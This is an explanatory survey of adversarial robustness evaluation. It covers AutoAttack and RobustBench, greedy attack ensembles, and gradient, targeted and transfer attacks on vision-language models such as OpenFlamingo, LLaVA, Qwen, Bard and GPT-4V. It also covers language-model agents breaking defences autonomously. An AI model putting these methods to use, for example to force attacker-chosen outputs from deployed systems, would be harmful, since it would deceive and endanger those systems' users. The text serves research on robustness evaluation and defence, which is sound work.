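Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations persist. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can break published defences without human help. A model receives a defence's code and must produce images that defeat it within the perturbation budget. The benchmark contains defences from research papers and simpler ones written as exercises.

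The agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the research defences. An agent using another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. Skill on clean teaching code therefore did not predict skill on research code, which is often untidy and poorly documented. These results date from early 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so the results are not a reliable measure of what current models can do.

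## How are models ranked by their robustness to these attacks?

An adaptive attack is designed for one defence, so it cannot be used to compare many. A ranking needs a procedure that runs identically on every model and is strong enough without adjustment. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses it to score models at one fixed budget per norm. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing both the fixed set of attacks and the fixed budget.

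### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in a single run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations towards each of nine target classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, also with 100 iterations for each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, in a single run of 5,000 queries.

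The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail.

Square Attack is a random search. With each query, it changes the perturbation inside a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares cover most of the image at first and shrink during the run. Since the attack uses only the model's outputs, misleading gradients do not affect it.

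Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the number of queries depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 195 queries per image on a model with no robust images and 7,566 on one with a robust accuracy of 77.1%. That works out to nearly 10,000 queries for an image that no attack breaks, about half of them from Square Attack.

### Why four attacks and not the best one

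Croce and Hein combine different kinds of attack because some models resist one kind almost completely but not another, and because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the models they tested, with the figure from each defence's original paper in the last column.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four | Published |
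|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
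| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

The cross-entropy attack fails on the Pang model, which has the problem with large logits described earlier. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the k-Winners-Take-All network, so robust accuracy stays at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack is by far the weakest on the Chan model. Targeted DLR is the most dependable of the four attacks. It never left robust accuracy more than 12 percentage points above the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

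The Wang and Zhang row illustrates the second reason. Targeted DLR and FAB did about equally well, but the four attacks together left robust accuracy more than two percentage points lower than either did alone.

On ordinary adversarially trained models, combining the attacks adds very little. For 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the targeted DLR attack alone came within 0.1 points of the full set. The other attacks mostly help avoid overestimating the robustness of unusual models, which an evaluator cannot identify in advance.

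### The 2020 test on published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, using the same settings for all of them. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported. For the other, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

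For 13 models the reduction was more than 10 points, and for eight of them it was more than 30. A few papers had used only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain some of the small reductions, but it cannot explain the larger ones.

The other six models were randomised, so Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness is enough to undo the misclassification. They tested three of the models at two perturbation budgets and the other three at one, which made nine evaluations. In every evaluation, robust accuracy was lower than published, by 5.9 to 37.7 percentage points.

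The corrected figures also changed which defences looked best. Wang and Zhang's model had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with about 47% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's model scores 26.93% and Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

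### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench keeps separate tables for each dataset and norm. Croce and colleagues limit perturbations to 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. They rank a model under the norm it was trained to resist.

A model has to meet three conditions, each of which rules out a kind of defence that tends to weaken standard attacks without removing errors:

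- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** A model that rounds its inputs, for instance, would need BPDA with a substitute chosen for that particular defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **It gives the same output every time.** Besides making gradients noisy, randomness can change the prediction for one image between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **It does not solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Backpropagation through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

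Submitters must also have a public paper and share the model's weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. Croce and colleagues accept that these conditions may bias the ranking by excluding some good defences. They prefer reliable scores for fewer models, and intend to relax the conditions if someone develops a standard test for the excluded types of defence.

### How a stronger attack corrects an entry

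Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation of a model listed on RobustBench. The leaderboard then shows both the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found, and it ranks models by the lowest accuracy.

Many corrections are tiny. The accuracy of several models by Gowal's group fell by a few hundredths of a percentage point because their original evaluation added the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack. The k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy fell much further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one.

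That case led them to add a warning to AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking, so the model needs an adaptive attack.

The most instructive corrections concern additions to models already in the table. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their mean. Another defence adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each modified model with its original, using the April 2026 RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

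| Addition | Original model, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the model with the addition scored one to five points higher than the original under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack brought it below the original. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, adding perturbations transferred from the original model was enough. The additions had made AutoAttack less effective without making the models more robust.

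RobustBench marks the neural ODE model as possibly unreliable but does not mark any of the three MeanSparse models. This is a gap in the warning, which can detect gradient masking only where 5,000 random queries find errors that the gradient attacks missed. Without the correction, the first MeanSparse model would now lead the CIFAR-10 table.

### The current leaders

On 2 April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and published in 2024. An ordinary network in the same ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

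The highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench table rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% today. The 2020 leader used extra real images, and the best model without them had 57.14%. Today's leader used synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data.

Most of that progress seems to come from data. Among models for which RobustBench lists no extra real or synthetic images, the best has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, only about one point higher than in 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) similarly attributes recent CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and attributes strong ImageNet results to larger networks.

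The CIFAR-10 table has no entries from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or the table may no longer be kept fully up to date. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to RobustBench's code as March 2025.

The most recent ImageNet comparison is by Scionis and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack on ten robust models in 2026. At a perturbation bound of 4/255, the highest robust accuracy was 53.9%. They tested only a selection of models, so the best ImageNet model overall may score higher. They also used only 1,000 images, so the top model beat the second, at 53.8%, by a single image.

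The only L-infinity model for ImageNet in the 2020 test, a network by Engstrom and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 27.6%. The same network appears to be in the 2026 comparison, where it had 32.2% on a different set of 1,000 images. The best of the ten models is about 22 points above that figure, a much larger rise than on CIFAR-10.

### Three objections to a single score

Scionis and colleagues raise three objections to ranking models by AutoAttack at one budget.

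The robustness curves of two models can cross, so their order at one ε need not hold at another. This happens in L2 with two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together and the other against L-infinity alone. At the customary budget of 0.5, the network trained against L-infinity alone has 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the other. At larger budgets, the network trained against all three overtakes it.

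They recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets to see how often this matters. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. In L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because models rank roughly by clean accuracy at very small budgets, and training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. These results therefore do not show that the order is unstable near the usual budget, where it matters most to someone using the ranking.

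Their second objection is that AutoAttack doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case. The third is that its computing time can't be adjusted, so evaluators can't shorten it to get a rougher estimate or extend it to get a better one.

### Choosing attacks greedily

An alternative is to build an ensemble from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which give the whole robustness curve in one run. The pool includes DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε as it runs. Most of the attacks can run with restarts, and all can target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

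The evaluator sets a total number of queries per image, and a greedy procedure decides how to divide them:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of raising one attack's share to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. For each, compute how much the ensemble's average optimality score (the AttackBench measure) would rise per added query.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query, and repeat until the queries run out or nothing helps.

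Suppose the ensemble scores 0.90. Adding 100 queries of attack A would raise the score to 0.92, and adding 500 of attack B would raise it to 0.95. B's total gain is larger, but A gains more per query (0.0002 versus 0.0001), so the procedure adds A first. It may still add B later if B finds perturbations that A misses.

Scionis and colleagues tested 17 models using 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue only if the result is close. More queries can lower a model's curve but never raise it, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model with a third of the queries.

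The procedure selects attacks by how much they add to the others, which can differ a lot from how well they perform alone. DDN ranked first in L2 on both datasets in AttackBench, but no L2 ensemble includes it. Every L2 ensemble includes ALMA, which had a much lower average in AttackBench but was the best attack on some models.

### How the new ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensemble with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They measured optimality scores over the whole curve and robust accuracy at the usual budgets. The table counts the models on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

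| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Customary budget, 12,000 queries | Average difference in robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

At the usual budget, the new ensembles are clearly stronger than AutoAttack in L2 and slightly weaker in L-infinity. The comparison over the whole curve is less exact because AutoAttack does not return smallest perturbations, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. In L-infinity, both methods score above 98% on every model and often differ by less than 0.1 points, so errors from the straight lines could determine which method scores higher on some models.

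Across the study's 30 models, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered L2 robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure only on models trained for L-infinity, by up to 4.8 points. On the four models trained for L2, it matched AutoAttack on three and was 0.1 points worse on the other. RobustBench ranks models under their training norm, so these results give little reason to doubt its L2 scores. But they show that AutoAttack can overestimate how well robustness carries over from one norm to another.

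In L-infinity, the two methods differed by at most 0.9 points on all 30 models. The methods share some attack ideas, but their agreement is still modest evidence that AutoAttack's L-infinity scores are close to the best that current gradient attacks can do on models of this kind.

The 4,000-query ensemble uses fewer queries than AutoAttack on most robust CIFAR-10 models, where AutoAttack averages 5,000 to 7,000 in L2 and L-infinity. On weak models, AutoAttack finishes after a few hundred. The 12,000-query ensemble uses more queries than AutoAttack did on any model, but one run covers every perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each.

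The pool contains only gradient-based methods, so the ensembles also lack a gradient-free attack like Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles would not properly evaluate defences with masked gradients. In the 2020 test, the k-Winners-Take-All network kept 32.34% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack and 20.44% under Square Attack. The optimality score would not reveal such a failure, because it measures distance from the best attack in the pool, and all the attacks in the pool could fail together.

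### A score without a chosen budget

To rank models without picking an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare each model's robustness curve with that of an imaginary best defence. For every image, this defence has the largest distance that any of the tested models achieves. The defence score, which they call the Defense Optimality Index, is

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the best defence's curve).

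As with the attack score, the area equals an average distance, with misclassified images counting as zero. Suppose model A's nearest errors on two images are at distances 1 and 3, and model B's are both at 2. Both models average 2. The best defence takes the larger distance on each image, 2 and 3, which average 2.5, so both models score 2/2.5 = 0.8. However, their robustness differs at particular budgets. At a budget of 1.5, A is robust on one image and B on both. At 2.5, A is still robust on one image and B on none.

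Ranking networks by the score can reverse their order by robust accuracy at the customary budget. In L2, the CIFAR-10 network trained for three norms scores 60.4% and the L-infinity network 59.5%, although the first has 12 points lower robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. In L-infinity, a network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest score, 87.7%, with 66.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. A network by Cui and colleagues has higher robust accuracy at that budget, 67.8%, but scores 83.8%.

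A model that ranks high under one norm can rank low under another. One network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 under L-infinity but 16th under L2. On ImageNet, however, three networks by Singh and colleagues rank near the top under all four norms tested, including L0.

The ranking barely depends on how many queries the attacks get. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Adding a model to the comparison also doesn't change the order of the others, because all the areas are divided by the same number. In this respect the defence score is more stable than the attack score in AttackBench.

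The average score still involves a choice of budget in effect, because it gives equal weight to every budget from zero up to the one at which the best defence no longer classifies any image correctly. This range can include perturbations large enough to change what an image shows, which the customary budgets are meant to exclude. A model can also raise its average by being extremely robust on a few easy images.

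### The case for one budget and one set of attacks

Testing at a fixed perturbation budget measures the share of images that resisted every attack up to that size, which should be too small to change an image's true class. Designers have usually trained the model for that budget. Two models may have no clear order if they were tested at different budgets, or if their curves of accuracy against budget cross.

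Using a fixed set of attacks prevents defenders from tuning them. In the 2020 test, the defenders had chosen their own attacks, step sizes and numbers of restarts, and nearly all the robustness figures they reported were too high. A fixed set also keeps old and new scores comparable. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04% in 2026, the same as in 2020, and its fall to 79th place reflects better models rather than a different test. An earlier project, RobustML, ran no standard attack and relied on outside researchers to test each claim. Croce and colleagues report that RobustML received too few evaluations to give a full picture.

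Ranking models by a standard test can lead researchers to select defences that happen to defeat that test, as with MeanSparse. RobustBench's second column reduces this problem only when someone attacks the model separately. A greedily chosen ensemble of attacks has the same weakness once it is published and fixed.

Other automatic methods keep the single perturbation budget and change only the attacks. According to Scionis and colleagues, AutoAE also builds its ensemble greedily, dividing iterations among attacks at one ε. Adaptive AutoAttack automatically adjusts the attack's settings to each model, so the test can vary without input from the defender.

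## Do the same attacks work on vision-language models?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and returns text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. White-box gradient attacks work on these models, and in the main tests a budget of 4/255 ruins nearly every output of undefended models. The attacks keep the same update rules but need a different loss, because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes. Success is also harder to judge, because two different sentences can both be right.

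### The image still has an ε-ball

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small connecting module converts them into a form the language model can accept as input, and the language model generates the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar vectors. All three parts are differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate from the output text to the pixels and keep the perturbation inside the same L-infinity ball as for a classifier.

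The prompt has no comparable L_p ball, because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and a small step away from one word does not lead to another word. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, consider images far easier to manipulate than text for this reason. The experiments below perturb only the image.

### Losses for captions, answers and similarity

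Let q be the prompt and y = (y₁, ..., y_m) the tokens of a caption or answer. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of that text:

L(x + δ, y) = −Σₗ log p(yₗ | y₁, ..., yₗ₋₁, q, x + δ).

The loss is cross-entropy summed over the tokens. If a three-token caption has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its likelihood is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. An untargeted attack maximises the loss for a correct text, and a targeted attack minimises it for a text the attacker has chosen.

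CLIP can also classify images by itself. The evaluator writes a description tₖ for every class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image. With φ as the image encoder and ψ as the text encoder, the score of class k is

zₖ = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

These similarities act as logits, so all the classifier losses apply. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran Auto-PGD on CLIP in *Robust CLIP*, with cross-entropy and with the targeted DLR loss, and reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 0% at a perturbation bound of 2/255.

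| Task | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | The caption no longer describes the image | The output contains the chosen sentence |
| Question answering | The answer matches none of the accepted ones | The model gives the chosen answer |
| Classification by similarity | A wrong class's description is the most similar | The chosen class's description is the most similar |

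An attacker can also maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂², the squared distance between the perturbed and clean image vectors. This requires no text and no pass through the language model, but a large distance does not guarantee a wrong output.

The likelihood loss has a similar weakness in untargeted attacks. If the reference caption is "A dog runs on the grass", the attack can make that sentence very unlikely by pushing the model towards "A puppy is running across a lawn", which means nearly the same thing. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because the goal is one exact sentence. If the model always picks its most probable token, it outputs the target only when every target token is the most probable one at its position, so longer targets tend to be harder.

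### OpenFlamingo under attack

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo-9B, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. They ran Auto-PGD for 500 iterations in 32-bit arithmetic, starting with a step size of ε instead of the usual 2ε because this made the attack stronger.

They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive sequences. The lowest possible score is 0, and good captions can score above 100. The table shows the untargeted results on two captioning and two question-answering datasets.

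| Dataset | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k, CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA, accuracy | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz, accuracy | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

Human captions shuffled at random among the COCO images score about 3, so at 4/255 the model's captions scored lower than captions written for other pictures. Adding four captioned example images to the prompt barely helped. The COCO score at 1/255 was then 11.30, even though the attacker perturbed only the main image.

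Targeted attacks needed many more iterations, as a test on 100 COCO images at 1/255 showed.

| Iterations | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

An evaluator who stopped after ten iterations would have concluded that nobody could control the model's captions. Success also depended on the target caption. With 500 iterations and a bound of 1/255, the attack produced "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of images but a longer sentence about vaccination for only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%.

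### A stronger attack in less time

Schlarmann and Hein used one reference text per image, which leaves room for the paraphrase problem. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced their attack with a sequence of cheaper ones:

1. Run Auto-PGD for 100 iterations in 16-bit arithmetic against each of an image's five human captions in turn.
2. After each run, drop the images whose caption score is already below a threshold (a CIDEr of 10 for COCO).
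3. Attack the remaining images in 32-bit arithmetic, starting from the most damaging perturbation so far.

For question answering, the sequence uses the five most common human answers, then adds targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and, on one of the two datasets tested, "Word". Those two answers are nearly always wrong, so targeting them serves the same purpose as Gowal and colleagues' runs towards individual classes.

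On 200 COCO images at 4/255, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score was 2.9 under the older attack and 1.1 under the new one. With an adversarially trained encoder in place of CLIP's, the scores were 55.6 and 21.7. The undefended model scored near zero under both attacks, but testing with only the older attack would overstate the robust model's score by a factor of more than two. The average run time fell from over five hours to 40 minutes. The comparison does not show how much of the extra strength comes from using several captions, because the precision and the starting points changed as well.

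Malik and colleagues found a similar gap on an undefended model, LLaVA-1.5. A single Auto-PGD run at 8/255 reduced its accuracy on the VQAv2 question-answering dataset to 26.3%, and a sequence like the one above reduced it to 0%.

### Training the image encoder to resist

Many vision-language models keep CLIP's encoder frozen, so a defender can replace it with a robust one and leave the rest alone. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ways of adversarially training the encoder on ImageNet. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, trains it to classify perturbed images correctly by their similarity to class descriptions. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It adjusts the encoder φ to minimise

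max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. This keeps the vectors for clean images close to the ones the language model already knows how to read. The training took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters. Both robust encoders had trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO CIDEr: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
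|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE reduces clean performance less than TeCoA does, and the two are about equally robust on VQAv2. Both still lose more than half of their clean captioning score under attacks at 4/255.

Targeted attacks all failed on these two robust encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 iterations per attack. With CLIP's encoder, all 150 attacks succeeded at 2/255, compared with 89 at 500 iterations. With FARE, none succeeded at 4/255. This is good evidence that FARE resists this attack at this budget, although zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

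Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on LLaVA with a FARE encoder largely succeeded again at 8/255, twice the bound used to train the encoder. They also tested encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained from the start on web-scale collections of images and captions. The COCO scores in the table include one of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP's encoder.

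| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | 8/255, single Auto-PGD run | 8/255, sequence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet classes only | 77.31 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 |

AdvXLCLIP-L almost matches CLIP on clean images and scores three times as high as FARE under the stronger attack. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the scale of AdvXLCLIP-L's image-text training and to the training not being tied to CLIP's original vectors. AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

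Extending adversarial training to the language model and connecting module added little robustness. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the average captioning score under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no robustness to the attack. Most of the robustness apparently has to come from the encoder.

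Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the image just before the model reads it raised an undefended model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This held even when the attack averaged its loss over noisy copies of the image. They acknowledge that the gain does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, so the noise probably makes the model's errors harder to find rather than reducing their number.

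### Newer open models

Open models released after LLaVA-1.5 (2023) also fail at small budgets. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5 at L-infinity budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or roughly 0.5/255 to 1.3/255. Their loss pushes the model's internal features away from those of the clean image and into directions that the next layer's weights shrink almost to zero.

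When every attack ran for 1,000 steps, this loss did more damage than the likelihood loss and five others on all three models. By one measure of word overlap, its relative advantage over the next-best loss reached 98% on Qwen2.5-VL, 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3% on Gemma 3. Ramanaik and colleagues chose which layers to use by testing the attack on a validation set, which may account for some of the advantage. Still, as with classifiers, an evaluator who tries only the standard loss can overestimate robustness.

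*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) ran targeted attacks on four small models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted them better than the others at small ε but became increasingly vulnerable as ε grew, so a ranking of these models may depend on ε. In one example, at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), Granite-Vision-3.2-2B described a military tank as an ambulance.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQAv2. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under PGD. This is weak evidence that Llama is more robust, because a model with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose, and a single PGD attack may work better against one architecture than the other.

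### Deciding whether a sentence is wrong

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the attack does. Fox and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer or is contained in one, so "no" counts as correct when the accepted answer is "snow". Such false matches make a model look more robust than it is.

Ramanaik and colleagues compare the attacked output with the model's own clean output instead of a human reference. This measures how much the text changed, so a correct description scores lower if its wording differs. *PDA* (2026) scores COCO captions with CLIPScore, a similarity computed from CLIP's vectors, so its results can't be compared with CIDEr scores on the same dataset.

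Targeted attacks are easier to score if the target is distinctive. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) uses the caption "A coconut." because it is far in meaning from every category in COCO, so the word is unlikely to appear by chance. An exact string search still misses outputs that express the target in other words. For targeted attacks on Qwen3-VL at budgets up to 4/255, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) instead asks four questions about each attacked image and has another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the replies. Asking several questions tests whether the model misreads the image or only gives one wrong reply. But the results depend on the judge, which can make mistakes.

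### Memory, precision and missing gradients

The weights of a model with seven billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic and 14 in 16-bit, not counting the intermediate results used in the backward pass. Fox and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic and gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of those results and recomputes the rest. Schlarmann and Hein stopped their main attacks at 500 iterations because their compute was limited, although they expected longer attacks to succeed more often.

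Lower precision saves memory but can weaken the attack. *Corrupted but Correct* runs Qwen2.5-VL in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, almost exactly the size of one 8-bit pixel level. If an attack stored its pixels in this format, steps smaller than half a level would be rounded away, and Auto-PGD's steps become that small after it halves them a few times. Storing the perturbation in a 32-bit format prevents this loss, but rounding inside the network can still distort the gradient.

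A model's standard software sometimes blocks gradients to the input image, which these attacks need. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this problem in Qwen2.5-VL's image-processing code. The researchers replaced the code's resizing and normalisation steps with differentiable equivalents during the attack, then tested the finished images with the original code. This test matters because small differences between the two versions could undo a perturbation.

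### Closed models

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a model whose weights are private. They can still attack it by querying it, but such attacks are much weaker. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, a search that used only answer probabilities reduced one open model's accuracy from 70.66% to 57.33% after 50 queries and to 49.33% after 300, a significantly smaller drop than the white-box attack caused. Many commercial services do not reveal even those probabilities.

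The other option is to transfer attacks from an open model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) develops this approach to stress-test deployed systems. Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Dong, Chen and colleagues where transferred images misled Google's Bard 22% of the time and GPT-4V 45% of the time. Those systems are now old, and the perturbations were large.

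Adversarial images transfer best between models that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made perturbations on OpenFlamingo with a bound of 4/255 and tested them on LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model. LLaVA's COCO score fell from 115.5 to 25.5, while a direct white-box attack reduced it to 3.1. An outside evaluator of a closed model could measure only the effect of the transfer attack, and would not know how much lower a white-box attack could push the score.
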